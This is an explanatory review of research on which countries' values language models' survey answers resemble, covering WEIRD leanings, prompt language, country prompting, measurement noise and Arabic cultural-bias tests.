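All the models were closest to English-speaking or Protestant European countries, apart from a few small neighbours such as Andorra, which was 0.21 from GPT-4o. They were generally farthest from countries in the map's African-Islamic region. GPT-4 matched its closest countries less well than the other models did, and was more than four times as far from Australia as GPT-4o was from Finland. GPT-3's average distance from the world's countries was 2.39, about the same as GPT-4o's, so the default position was no closer overall after four years of development.

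All five models leaned towards self-expression. They differed more on the secular axis, where GPT-3 and GPT-4 were near the global average and GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4o were more secular. The models therefore leaned towards WEIRD values much more consistently on self-expression than on secularism.

The models were told to answer as an average human being. Few people live in Finland or anywhere like it, so a model that followed this instruction accurately would land far from Finland. GPT-4o's position near Finland shows at least that it portrays the average human being inaccurately. It is less clear evidence of how the model would answer in its usual role as an assistant. *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas* (2026) found a similar error when a model told to answer as a "typical person" landed among the Catholic countries of Europe.

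### Why one study points to the United States and the other to Finland

Tao and colleagues list the three countries nearest to each of the four models in the table, and the United States is not among them for any model. Uruguay, one of the two nearest neighbours in *Which Humans?*, is about 1.57 from GPT-4o on the map, nearly eight times as far as Finland.

The choice of questions probably explains much of this. Americans are more religious and more patriotic than most northern Europeans, and the map has a question on each subject. With only ten questions, a difference on one or two can change which country is nearest. Across 262 variables, the same differences have much less effect, and Americans may match GPT on many of the other variables.

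The results also depend on how distance is measured. Atari and colleagues used all their variables, while the map keeps only two dimensions. The map would not show GPT's outlying answers on other dimensions, which could make the match with Finland look closer than it is. The two studies also used different models and different numbers of countries.

Neither study is therefore good evidence that GPT has the values of one particular country. Their results agree much more closely on broad regions. In both, GPT's values were close to those of the richer Western countries and far from those of poorer countries in Africa and Asia.

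### Earlier comparisons with opinion polls

Two other studies from 2023 used public opinion polls. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with 60 groups of Americans, defined by characteristics such as age, income, religion and politics. It used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization.

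Instead of sampling answers, the researchers read off the probability that a model gave to each option. They then measured how far people's answers would have to move to match the model's:

alignment = 1 − (average steps per person ÷ (number of options − 1))

Suppose 100 people answer a question with four options. Forty choose "a great deal", 30 "a fair amount", 20 "not too much" and 10 "not at all", while a model always chooses "a fair amount". To match the model, 40 people would have to move down one step, 20 up one and 10 up two. That makes 80 steps, or 0.8 per person, so the alignment is 1 − 0.8 ÷ 3 = 0.73. The researchers averaged these scores over all the questions.

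The table compares two OpenAI models. Davinci had been through pretraining only, and text-davinci-003 through post-training as well.

| Group of Americans | Alignment with davinci | Alignment with text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 |

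Davinci was closest to moderates and people on low incomes, and text-davinci-003 to liberals and people on high incomes. But text-davinci-003 was a worse match than davinci for every group in the table, including liberals. It became relatively liberal because its match with conservatives fell twice as much as its match with liberals.

The scores were lower partly because text-davinci-003 typically assigned more than 99% of its probability to a single option. For example, it assigned more than 99% to approval of Joe Biden, a level of agreement that even a group of Democrats would be unlikely to reach. Santurkar and colleagues describe the result as close to a caricature of liberal opinion.

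Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) made the comparison international in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*. They tested a model from their own company, Anthropic, on 2,203 questions from Pew's international polls and 353 from the World Values Survey. By default, its answers were most like those of people in the United States, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries.

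Their similarity score is 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities. Unlike the measure in the American study, it ignores the order of the options. If everyone in a country answered "strongly agree", a model that always answered "agree" would get the same score as one that always answered "strongly disagree".

South American countries are among the closer matches in both this study and *Which Humans?*, even though the models came from different companies. This agreement suggests that Uruguay's position was not a fluke. The studies aren't fully independent, since both used the seventh round of the World Values Survey, but most of Durmus and colleagues' questions came from other polls.

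### What "GPT resembles WEIRD populations" means

When researchers ask GPT models survey questions without naming a country, the models' answers are generally closer to the national averages of rich, mostly Western countries than to those of poorer countries elsewhere.

A model can be closer to one population than to others and still answer unlike any of them. Santurkar and colleagues found that each of their 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models was. Durmus and colleagues found a similar gap when they asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. Forty-one percent of Americans, 49% of Turks and 83% of Russians chose the economy, but the Anthropic model gave that answer a probability of 1.35%. Of the three populations, the model was closest to Americans, but Americans were much closer to Turks than to the model.

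National averages also hide disagreement within countries. If half of a country's people rated the justifiability of abortion at 1 out of 10 and the other half at 9, a model that always answered 5 would match the average exactly but nobody's actual rating. Similarly, a model close to the average American could still be a poor match for many Americans. All nine models in the American study matched people aged 65 and over, widowed people and frequent churchgoers relatively badly. An elderly, devout American might therefore find GPT's answers nearly as far from their own views as someone in Jordan would, although no study has compared the two directly.

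A model's resemblance to a group can also vary by subject. Text-davinci-003 was closest to liberals overall but closer to conservatives on religion. Naming a single nearest country or group averages over these differences, so it is a poor guide to how a model will answer on a particular issue.

The claim also doesn't necessarily apply to other models. Zhou and colleagues compared five and found that GPT-3.5 was the closest to WEIRD countries and the multilingual model BLOOM the least close. Atari told MacAndrew that repeating the analysis on newer models gave largely the same results, even with the questions in Spanish. The models' position is also only a default. Tao and colleagues could usually move a GPT model closer to a country's values by naming that country in the prompt.

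All these results concern answers to multiple-choice questions. People's answers to the World Values Survey correlate with how they behave, but Tao and colleagues caution against assuming the same of a model. GPT-4o's position near Finland is a reason to check whether it gives Jordanian users advice better suited to a Finnish family, but doesn't show that it does.

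## What changes a model's cultural position: developer, language and assigned country

Most of the evidence that language models answer like people in WEIRD societies comes from GPT models that OpenAI released before 2025. Newer models from several companies mostly lean the same way, and some go further than any country's average. A developer's home country makes little difference on moral questions. Asking in another language changes a model's answers but often doesn't bring them closer to the answers of people who speak that language. Naming a country in the prompt works better on average, but it makes the match much worse for some countries.

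### Twenty-five models on the cultural map

In mid-2026 The Economist asked 25 leading models questions from the World Values Survey and used the answers to place them on the survey's cultural map. According to Why Evolution Is True's *More biases of AI models* (2026), most of them were in the same corner as the rich Western democracies, but were generally more secular and individualist than those countries.

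Grok, from Elon Musk's company xAI, was an exception. It scored high on self-expression but was more traditional than nearly every country. On questions from a survey of American voters, however, it was as socially liberal as most of the other models, so it doesn't fit the profile of a typical religious conservative. This combination of values is rare in human populations.

Models from one developer can also lie far apart, so the developer is a poor guide to a model's position. In The Economist's chart, DeepSeek R1 and DeepSeek V4 Flash are at opposite ends of the secular axis, while R1 is almost in the same place as OpenAI's GPT-4o. However, the map is based on so few questions that one or two different answers can account for a large distance.

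### Claude's answers and the countries' averages

In *Does Claude's Constitution Have a Culture?*, Pourdavood (2026) chose 55 survey questions on which countries disagree strongly and asked Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 each of them five times. Claude's answers correlated at 0.86 with Germany's averages, 0.85 with the Netherlands' and 0.84 with New Zealand's. The United States ranked 14th, at 0.77, and Libya ranked last, at 0.28.

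Claude gave usable answers more than once to 47 of the questions. On 31 of these, its answers were outside the range of averages for the 90 countries compared. The table shows four of them.

| Question | Claude's answer | Country averages |
|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality is justifiable (1 to 10) | 10 | 1.12 to 9.02 |
| The death penalty is justifiable (1 to 10) | 1 | 1.67 to 7.18 |
| Men make better leaders (4 is strongest disagreement) | 4 | 1.73 to 3.69 |
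| Income equality (1 to 10) | 2 | 4.37 to 9.37 |

This result is less strange than it sounds, because an answer at the end of the scale will almost always be outside the range of country averages. A country's average can reach 10 only if every respondent answers 10, whereas Claude gave the same answer in all five runs on 40 of the 47 questions. Claude's 10 on homosexuality would be an unremarkable answer in the country that averaged 9.02, where more than half of the respondents must have answered 9 or 10 for the average to exceed 9.

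Claude's answer of 2 on income equality is better evidence that it is unusual, because 2 is not the end of the scale and is more than two points below the lowest average. Many individuals may still give that answer.

Pourdavood acknowledges that the instruction to choose the option that "best represents your view" may have encouraged extreme answers. Because the questions were selected for being divisive, the figure of 31 out of 47 is also weak evidence of how Claude answers questions on less contested subjects. When Pourdavood combined the relevant questions into the map's two dimensions, Claude's self-expression score was 1.88, barely above Denmark's 1.87, and its secular score was moderate. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, gave nearly the same answers as Sonnet (correlation 0.96). These two Claude models are therefore more alike than the DeepSeek models on The Economist's map.

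### Chinese models with American answers

China's government requires models developed there to embody socialist values, so Chinese models are a good test of whether the developer's country matters. *Made-in China, Thinking in America* (Haslett, Huang and colleagues, 2025) compared ten Chinese and ten American models with thousands of people from the two countries. It used 19 World Values Survey questions about whether actions such as divorce or cheating on taxes are justifiable, and a 36-item questionnaire on moral concerns such as care, loyalty and purity.

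The researchers first standardized each person's and each model's ratings, so that someone who rates everything high would not look different from someone who rates everything low. They then calculated the similarity between a model and each person. With standardized ratings, their measure equals an ordinary correlation, which is high if the model and the person find the same things relatively acceptable.

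On both questionnaires, the models were more similar to Americans than to Chinese people. On the survey questions, their similarity to individual Americans was about 0.30 higher than to individual Chinese people. The fitted gap was about 0.285 for the Chinese models and 0.315 for the American ones, so the developer's country changed it by only about 10%. The models and the Americans were more accepting of homosexuality and casual sex than the Chinese participants were, and less accepting of corporal punishment and of claiming government benefits without being entitled to them.

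The main comparison on the survey questions covers only 15 of the 20 models, because the other five refused some questions. On the moral questionnaire, the average answers of the Chinese participants were themselves slightly more similar to the answers of individual Americans than to those of individual Chinese people. Part of the models' resemblance to Americans may therefore come from how much opinions vary within China. This can't explain all of it, because the lean towards Americans was substantially larger in all 20 models than in the Chinese average.

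Luther and Brown (2025), in *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, reached a similar result with Geert Hofstede's questionnaire for comparing national cultures. It scores a population on six dimensions, such as individualism and acceptance of unequal power, each designed to run from 0 to 100. The researchers added up the differences between a model's six scores and a country's. With English prompts that named no country, DeepSeek-V3 was 68.5 points from the United States, or about 11 per dimension, and GPT-5 was 76.75 points away. Both DeepSeek models in the study stayed closer to the United States than to China even when the researchers prompted them in Chinese and told them to answer as Chinese people.

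Neither study shows that Chinese and American models agree on politics. Haslett and colleagues left out questions about political regimes because the survey did not include them in China. In The Economist's test, DeepSeek firmly denied that Taiwan is an independent country. A developer's country may therefore have a large effect on answers about subjects that the country's government controls, while having very little effect on answers about divorce.

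### Asking the same question in another language

Models learn each language largely from what its speakers write, so one might expect a question in Arabic to bring out the values of Arabic speakers. Wedgwood, Thaker and colleagues (2026), in *Personalization, Personas, and Forecasting in Value Alignment*, tested this with 101 survey questions in seven languages. They took each model's answers to plain English prompts as a starting point and calculated:

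improvement = distance from people before the change − distance from people after it

Distances run from 0 to 1, and the four models' answers were at first about 0.31 to 0.37 away from people's. A positive value means changing the prompt moved the answers closer to those of the people it was supposed to match. The first column of the table shows the effect of changing only the language, and the others show the effect of also naming a country in three ways.

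| Model | Language only | "I am from…" | "Answer as if you are from…" | "How would someone from… answer?" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | −0.005 | 0.007 | 0.031 | 0.073 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.010 | 0.018 | 0.019 | 0.019 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.012 | 0.038 | 0.059 | 0.075 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.034 | −0.007 | 0.020 | 0.034 |

Changing the language moved the models' answers by 0.11 to 0.14 on average, but three of the four models ended up slightly farther from people who speak the new language.

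In *Multilingual large language models and cultural diversity*, Vicario, Bilancini and Boncinelli (2026) asked GPT-4o-mini moral questions in the languages that interviewers had used in each country. The model's answers varied considerably between languages, but they matched people's answers best in English-speaking and Western European countries. On bribery, tax cheating and fare dodging, its answers were stricter than people's in almost every country and nearly the same in every language.

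A prompt's language also can't identify a country when several countries share that language. In *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) asked four models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, how acceptable people in various societies find everyday behaviour. Algerians and Saudis had given different answers to an identical Arabic questionnaire, but none of the models reproduced that difference, whether the prompt was in English or Arabic. Across 16 societies, prompting in the local language modestly improved the models' estimates, which shows that it can help when the prompt also names the society.

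The prompt's language can even have opposite effects on different models. In *When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?*, Jeripity Venkata (2026) asked three models for advice on dilemmas such as an arranged marriage, and had two other models rate the advice from 1 (collectivist) to 5 (individualist). When the prompt named the user's country, using the local language instead of English made Claude Sonnet 4.5's advice 0.14 points more collectivist and Gemini 2.5 Flash's 0.14 points more individualist. It had no significant effect on GPT-5.4's advice.

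The same paper reports that everywhere except Japan, models give more individualist advice than local values would predict. That claim is much less reliable, because several of the survey question numbers the paper lists seem to belong to other subjects. For example, the paper uses question 45 for attitudes to divorce, but Haslett and colleagues list divorce as question 185. This doesn't affect the comparison between languages, which doesn't depend on these questions.

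Language may have a stronger effect on answers to political questions. In research described by The Economist, Hannah Waight and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and other models politically charged questions in English and 37 other languages. The less free a country's media, the more the answers in its language favoured its government compared with the answers in English. *Clash of Languages* (2026), which covers 16 languages and 14 political topics, found that the direction and size of the language effect vary by topic. A single average effect for Chinese or Arabic would therefore hide much of this variation.

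### Does language or model matter more?

Researchers disagree about what changes a model's cultural position, partly because they compare different things. Zhong, Yun and Sun (2024) concluded in *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* that the language of the prompt and the size of the model matter most. Llama 2 models of different sizes differed more from each other in their values than Llama 2 did from Mixtral, which comes from a different company.

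Language also mattered more than the choice of model in *Measuring Ideological Variations in Large Language Models*. Han and Liu asked GPT, Llama, Qwen and DeepSeek models 260 survey questions in English and in simplified and traditional Chinese, repeating each question 300 times per language. The answers grouped by language, so a model's Chinese answers were more like another model's Chinese answers than its own English answers. But on most questions the difference between languages was close to zero, and a minority of questions with large differences accounts for much of the separation.

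In Luther and Brown's results, by contrast, the effect of language depended on the model. When prompted in Chinese, GPT-4.1 came within 89.25 points of China, a close match by their standard, while GPT-5 and the DeepSeek models never came near a close match. The much older GPT-4 was closer to China than to the United States even in English, although it matched neither well. These figures are fairly rough because each model completed only 20 questionnaires per prompt.

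Much of the disagreement arises because "model" can mean either the developer's country or the particular model someone uses. In the study by Haslett and colleagues, language mattered more than the developer's country. Matching the language to a participant's nationality raised similarity on the survey questions by 0.042, while matching the developer's country raised it by only 0.008. The particular model may still matter more than language, because two models from the same country, or even the same company, can give very different answers, as The Economist's map shows.

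These findings do not show that changing the language reliably brings models' answers closer to people's. Han and Liu measured how much models' answers change, while Wedgwood and colleagues measured whether they move towards people's answers. Models' answers can change a lot without moving any closer to people's.

### Telling the model which country it comes from

Tao and colleagues also tested country prompting, in which the GPT models answered the map questions as an average human being "born in" and "living in" each country on the map. The average distance between GPT-4o's answers and a country's position on the map fell by about a third, from 2.42 to 1.57. For GPT-4 it fell from 2.69 to 1.65, but for GPT-3 only from 2.39 to 2.11.

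The average hides very different results for individual countries.

| Country or territory | Distance from GPT-4o by default | Distance when the prompt names it |
|---|---|---|
| Jordan | 4.10 | 0.36 |
| Finland | 0.20 | 2.43 |
| Switzerland | 0.45 | 2.48 |
| Luxembourg | 0.59 | 2.72 |
| Taiwan | 2.40 | 3.94 |

Naming a country in the prompt improved GPT-4o's match with 71% of countries, and left it the same or made it worse for the rest. Jordan went from the worst match of all to a good one, while Finland went from the best match to a poor one, about as far from GPT-4o as the average country was before any prompting. An app that added each user's country to the prompt would therefore serve Jordanians better and Finns worse than one that didn't.

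Newer models show a similar pattern. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, naming a country helped most for places such as Jordan, Egypt and India, and least for Britain, Canada and the United States. GPT-5.4 improved more than twice as much when asked to predict someone else's answer as when asked to answer as that person. Gemini had the largest improvement, but it gave usable answers to only 79% of the questions in that condition.

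Developing a model for a particular region did not remove the need for better prompts. When asked to predict how people in Egypt, Jordan and Morocco would answer, Jais-2-8B, a model built for Arabic, moved slightly away from those people's actual answers (−0.022), while GPT-5.4 moved towards them (0.114). Jais is a small model, so its result may reflect its size more than its training.

Changing the prompt language and naming a country together may not help either. Bulté and Rigouts Terryn (2026) tested ten models in 11 languages and found that naming a country brought answers closer to people's than changing the language did. Doing both worked no better than naming the country in English. Haslett and colleagues found small gains from each. By their figures, switching from English to Chinese and from an American to a Chinese identity would narrow the models' 0.30 lean towards Americans by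 about 0.16, which is more than the "slight" effect they describe but not enough to remove the lean.

Mentioning where the user lives can have even less effect. Pourdavood asked Claude for advice in prompts that included "I'm writing to you from" and one of 12 countries. In three-quarters of the comparisons, the position implied by the advice did not change. When it did, it moved towards the country's values 60% of the time. Unlike Tao and colleagues, Pourdavood never asked the model to take on another identity, so the studies don't necessarily conflict. Claude may be able to describe Egyptian opinion without reflecting it in advice to someone in Egypt.

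Changing a model's assigned identity also has little effect unless the change involves a country. Eren, Brennen and colleagues (2026), in *Occupational Prompting Reveals Cultural Bias in Large Language Models*, told five open models to answer the map's questions as members of 234 occupations. The answers shifted a little, becoming more secular for auditors and more traditional for theologians, but generally stayed in the Western part of the map.

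### How a bias becomes a caricature

Naming a country may lead a model to exaggerate that country's distinctive features. Suppose 60% of people in country A and 40% in country B say religion is very important to them. If a model gives every simulated person the most likely answer for their country, the simulated figures will be 100% and 0%, and the gap will grow from 20 points to 100. Models exaggerate in a similar way when they portray a mostly female job as entirely female.

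Chae, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Cultural Divergence Preservation*, measured how much models exaggerate the differences between countries. They used country prompting to simulate 300 people in each of six countries and asked them six survey questions. For each question, they calculated how much the countries' answers differed from the average of all six, and divided this by the same figure for real people. A result of 100% means that the simulated countries differ as much as the real ones. The four models they tested scored between 184% and 461%.

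With these prompts, the answers were thus no longer too Western, but they differed too much between countries. More detailed descriptions of each simulated person instead reduced the differences to between 14% and 28% of the real ones, partly because the researchers drew traits such as beliefs and lifestyle from a list that took no account of the country. The score also ignores the direction of the differences, so it could stay the same if a model swapped the answers of Kenyans and Germans.

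Eriksson and colleagues used short prompts that named a society and asked for its average rating of behaviour such as laughing or flirting in a particular place, not for the answers of individuals. Even with the society named, the models' estimates varied less than half as much between the 90 societies as the real ratings did. The models were also poor at telling which societies were stricter, with average correlations of only 0.23 to 0.33.

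The two findings are compatible because the tasks differ. A model that estimates an average doesn't have to choose one answer for each person, so it avoids the mechanism in the example about religion. The subject probably matters too. In the study by Eriksson and colleagues, models estimated differences between societies most accurately for kissing and flirting, and least accurately for ordinary behaviour such as talking or reading a newspaper. In the tests by Wedgwood and colleagues, naming a country helped most on religion and least on subjects such as trust in institutions. Models seem to capture the differences that people often write about, but they can overstate these and miss the others.

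An exaggerated idea of Finnishness may explain what went wrong with Finland. GPT-4o already answered like a Finn, so the instruction to be Finnish had no Western bias to correct and could only move its answers away from Finland's. Tao and colleagues' distances don't show which way the answers moved, so they can't confirm this explanation. GPT-4o's default answers were much further from Jordanian values, so even a crude idea of those values brought them far closer.

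### Is "WEIRD" still the right description?

"Western" still describes the direction most models lean. The pattern of Claude's answers is far closer to Germany's than to Libya's, and even Chinese models answer moral questions more like Americans than Chinese people. Grok fits the label on self-expression but not on religion and tradition, so it needs a separate description.

WEIRD is a poorer description of a model's own position. Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to rate everyday behaviour without naming a society, then compared the ratings with the models' own estimates for 90 societies. The estimate for the United States was the closest match for three models and the second closest for the fourth. When the researchers compared the same ratings with those of real people, the United States ranked only between 4th and 24th, so the models were closer to their own idea of Americans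 than to real Americans.

A model's answer can lie beyond every country's average and still be within the range of individual people's answers. Pourdavood compared Claude with countries, not with individual respondents, and many people hold more extreme views than their country's average. A better test would count how many respondents gave nearly the same set of answers as Claude. If a few percent of Danes did, it would be more accurate to say that Claude answers like a very liberal Dane than that it holds values no human society has produced.

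## Whether survey answers measure a model's values

Suppose a model rates the importance of God at 3 out of 10. If another run of the same prompt gives 6, or a friendlier prompt gives 8, the first answer reflects chance and wording more than any lasting tendency in the model. Critics argue that many survey results have this problem. Their evidence weakens precise claims, such as that a model answers like a Finn, much more than the general claim that models lean towards WEIRD populations.

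### Thirty ways of asking ten questions

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, put the cultural map's ten questions to 12 models from American, European, Chinese and Saudi-Chinese developers. They followed the method Tao and colleagues had used on GPT models, but with 30 versions of the instruction, which gave each of ten descriptions of the respondent in a neutral, a friendly and a combative tone. The combative versions told the model to answer directly or frankly.

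For each model and question, they calculated:

noise-to-signal ratio = (spread across runs + spread across prompts) ÷ spread between models

The first spread is the standard deviation across ten repeats of one prompt, the second across the 30 versions, and the third across the 12 models' average answers. If the ratio is above 1, a single answer can't reliably distinguish the model from the average model.

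On the importance of God, Google's small Gemma 2 2B gave answers that varied by 1.62 points between runs and 1.52 between prompts. The models' average answers varied by 1.90 points, so Gemma's ratio was (1.62 + 1.52) ÷ 1.90 = 1.65. GPT-4o-mini gave the same answer in every run, and its answers varied by 0.71 points between prompts, so its ratio was about 0.4.

Nguyen and Ahmad could calculate the ratio in 117 cases, and it was above 1 in 49 of them. The highest ratio, 5.56, was for AceGPT-7B, an Arabic-oriented model, on abortion, but it is based on only five usable answers across runs and nine across prompts. The table shows some of the models' positions with neutral prompts.

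| Model | Self-expression | Secular | Questions with a ratio above 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 3.66 | 0.18 | 6 of 10 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6.05 | −1.72 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.28 | 0.39 | 1 of 10 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.66 | −1.51 | 4 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 1.81 | 3.96 | 0 of 10 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.38 | −0.60 | 2 of 10 |

Claude's figure is probably too low, because the researchers had no way to vary its random seed and recorded no variation between runs.

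Changing only the tone moved Mistral-7B by 2.4 units, about as far as GPT-4o was from Taiwan in the study by Tao and colleagues. Qwen2.5-3B, the steadiest model tested, moved by just 0.11, but it was too far up the secular axis to fit on the paper's map. Steady answers are necessary for a good measurement, but they don't guarantee that the survey measures the same thing in a model as in a person.

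Two models have no position because they refused some questions. Across the 30 versions of the instruction, Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer about homosexuality or abortion, and AceGPT-7B gave none about how proud it was of its nationality. These subjects divide countries sharply, and developers often train models to be careful with them, so leaving out models that refuse could bias a comparison.

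Rewording a question to avoid refusals is also a problem, because it can change the result. The median ratio for one question was 1.45 when the researchers asked about "the role of God" and 0.95 when they used the survey's original wording.

### Telling models apart is not the same as finding a lean

The "signal" in this ratio is the spread between models, so the ratio tests whether researchers can tell models apart, not whether they all lean the same way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 12 models' average ratings of homosexuality lie between 8.6 and 9.4, with a spread of 0.3, and that each model's noise is 0.6. The ratio is 2, which clearly fails the test. But national averages run from about 1 to 9, so every model is plainly at the liberal end.

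The result also depends on which models are compared. Adding one model with bizarre answers would increase the spread between models and lower the other models' ratios, even though their answers would be no steadier than before.

The formula is also deliberately strict. Independent sources of variation partly cancel out, so statisticians normally combine them by adding their squares and taking the square root. That would reduce Gemma's ratio on God from 1.65 to 1.17, and about a dozen of the 49 failures would drop below 1. The ratio also applies to a single answer, whereas careful studies average many. If differences between prompts were random, averaging the answers to 30 prompts would reduce Gemma's 1.52 points of prompt noise to about 0.28. But averaging can't remove the effect of something all the prompts share, such as being in English.

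The Western lean reappeared on one axis, where all ten models with a position were on the self-expression side of the map. On the other axis, four of the ten were more traditional than the average country, so the study gives little support to the idea that models are uniformly secular.

### Reversed options and a missing middle

Trivial changes in a question's format can shift a model's answers as much as differences between countries do. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions that people in 15 countries had answered. They reversed the order of the options, or asked for an option's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved a model's answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the countries. The spread between countries is a better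 benchmark than the spread between models for judging claims about which country a model resembles.

People also react to the order and wording of survey options. *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses* (Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier, 2025) reports biases like those of human respondents in over 167,000 answers from nine models to altered World Values Survey questions. Sensitivity to format therefore doesn't prove that a model, or a person, has no stable tendencies.

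Some older models seemed to have no values to measure. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* tested 43 models on a US Census Bureau survey and found that they favoured options labelled "A". Once the researchers shuffled the options, the answers were close to random. A model that answers at random will look most like whichever group of people is most evenly divided, even if it has learned nothing about that group. Random answering can't explain all the newer results, since GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini rated homosexuality 10 out of 10 under all 30 of Nguyen and Ahmad's prompts.

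Removing the neutral option can create a preference. *Utility Engineering* found that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than in others when it had to choose. Khan and colleagues repeated the comparison for the same 11 countries using rating scales. GPT-4o again favoured some countries on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but it chose "no preference" every time on a five-point scale. The ranking of countries therefore depended on forcing a choice. The neutral answers may be a trained response to a sensitive question, so they don't prove that GPT-4o would treat people equally.

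Khan and colleagues also tested whether a few cultural dimensions predict the rest. Groupings of countries based on one or two of Hofstede's six dimensions matched the groupings based on all six little better than chance. This was true of human data as well as the models' answers, so it is a reason to distrust small questionnaires in general. The researchers did not conclude that cultural surveys of models are fundamentally invalid.

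### Answers that match no population

Another objection is that the pattern in models' answers doesn't match that of any human group. In *Machine Bias. How Do Generative Language Models Answer Opinion Polls?* (2025), Boelaert, Coavoux and colleagues found that models' answers on each topic were strongly biased and varied little, but that the bias changed randomly from one topic to the next. They call this "machine bias". A summary of the research, *Les LLM ont-ils leur propre vision du monde ?* (2024), adds that the bias is "not easily related to any given social group".

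This and the WEIRD finding can both be true, although they seem to conflict. Suppose a model's answers to five questions differ from the world average by 3, −2, 4, −1 and 1 points in the Western direction. Its answers are on average one point towards the West, but the label "Western" would be a poor guide to its next answer. Similarly, Atari and colleagues found that GPT was closest to WEIRD populations but still an outlier from all of them.

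A model's answers can also match a country's averages without being linked to each other as people's answers are. For example, people who want religion to have a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, calculated such links between 143 questions and compared them across four small models and several countries. On his measure, the links differed by 0.64 to 0.95 between human populations, but by 1.62 between Americans and the Mistral model that best matched American averages. That model's answers were also much more tightly linked than Americans' answers.

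Each model answered the whole questionnaire in one conversation, so its earlier answers were part of the input for later ones and may have made them more consistent. Separate single-turn prompts might give a different result.

Libovický also found that the method of choosing each next word could greatly change how closely a model matched a country. When the Mistral model reasoned before answering, its answers were 0.022 from American averages with ordinary random sampling and 0.188 when the software always chose the likeliest next word. The most different pair of countries in the comparison, Germany and Iran, were only 0.069 apart.

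### Why simulated people are too alike

Researchers who use models to replace survey respondents need realistic variation as well as accurate averages. *Diagnosing the Demographic Distributions of LLM-Based Synthetic Persona Data* (2026) cites evidence that simulated averages can look right while the spread of answers and the relationships between them are wrong. In *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*, newer models, including GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash, still gave answers that varied much less than people's.

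One reason is that a description leaves out most of what makes people differ. Two 45-year-old Catholic teachers from the same town may disagree about abortion because of their families, friends or experiences. If a researcher gives a model the same short description of both, the model will usually give whichever answer it associates most with such a person. *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026) discusses such answers as over-determined by the description.

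Post-training may narrow the answers further by concentrating probability on a few highly rated replies. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites evidence that training on human ratings reduces the variety of models' output, but notes that the evidence doesn't prove such training caused the lack of variety in simulated respondents.

Raising the sampling temperature makes a model's answers more varied but can also change the average opinion. In this invented example, a model answers on a five-point scale. The second row shows the effect of doubling the temperature, and the third shows the result of using the correction proposed in *Improving Cross-Cultural Survey Simulation with Calibrated Value Personas*.

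| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original answers | 1% | 1% | 4% | 90% | 4% | 3.95 |
| Temperature doubled | 6% | 6% | 13% | 61% | 13% | 3.68 |
| Doubled, then corrected | 2% | 3% | 10% | 65% | 19% | 3.95 |

Doubling the temperature makes the unlikely answers more common. The average falls because more of the scale lies below 4 than above it. The correction multiplies each option's probability by exp(β × option number) and chooses β so that the average returns to 3.95. The answers are more varied, but researchers still need human data to know how much variety to aim for.

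Asking a model to estimate how a group's answers are distributed may work better than having it answer as each member in turn. *Latent-Predisposition Personas for Heterogeneous and Reliable LLM Survey Simulation* (2026) cites research in which models did better at describing groups than at simulating them.

### Filling gaps in Arabic sentences

If the Western lean were only a product of questionnaires, it should disappear in tests that don't ask for opinions. *Having Beer after Prayer?* (Naous, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) introduced such a test, called CAMeL. It uses Arabic sentences from social media with a name, food, drink or similar item removed. In one, the writer praises their own Arab cooking and mentions the dish they made that day, which is left blank. The test compares the probabilities the model gives to Arab and Western dishes in that blank.

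The researchers compared every Arab item in a sample with every Western one:

cultural bias score = comparisons in which the Western item is likelier ÷ all comparisons

With 50 items of each kind, there are 2,500 comparisons per sentence, and the score is the percentage that the Western item wins. In sentences that clearly call for an Arab item, a good model should score close to zero. The 16 models, which included GPT-4 and several trained only on Arabic, generally scored between 40% and 60%.

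Scores were about the same for sentences with no cultural clue. A score of 50% means no preference, although the researchers describe these results as a preference for Western items. The test is better evidence that the models ignored the Arab context than that they favoured the West. An Arabic speaker might still reasonably expect the models to favour Arab names and dishes most of the time.

The stories the models wrote in Arabic showed a clearer pattern. Characters with Arab names were more often poor and traditional, while those with Western names were more often wealthy or likeable. GPT-4 and the Arabic model JAIS-Chat often described the characters with Arab names as born into a poor, modest family.

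Part of the gap in such tests comes from language. Naous and Xu (2025), in *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, translated the material and found that models usually adapted to Arab contexts better in English than in Arabic. The Arabic name of the dish makloube, for instance, also means "flipped", while the word for lasagna has only one meaning. When Llama 3.3 70B picked out place names in Arabic texts, it was right 81% of the time for Arab places and 96% for Western ones. In English, it was right about 99% of the time for both. A poor score in Arabic can therefore reflect difficulty with ambiguous words as well as a cultural leaning.

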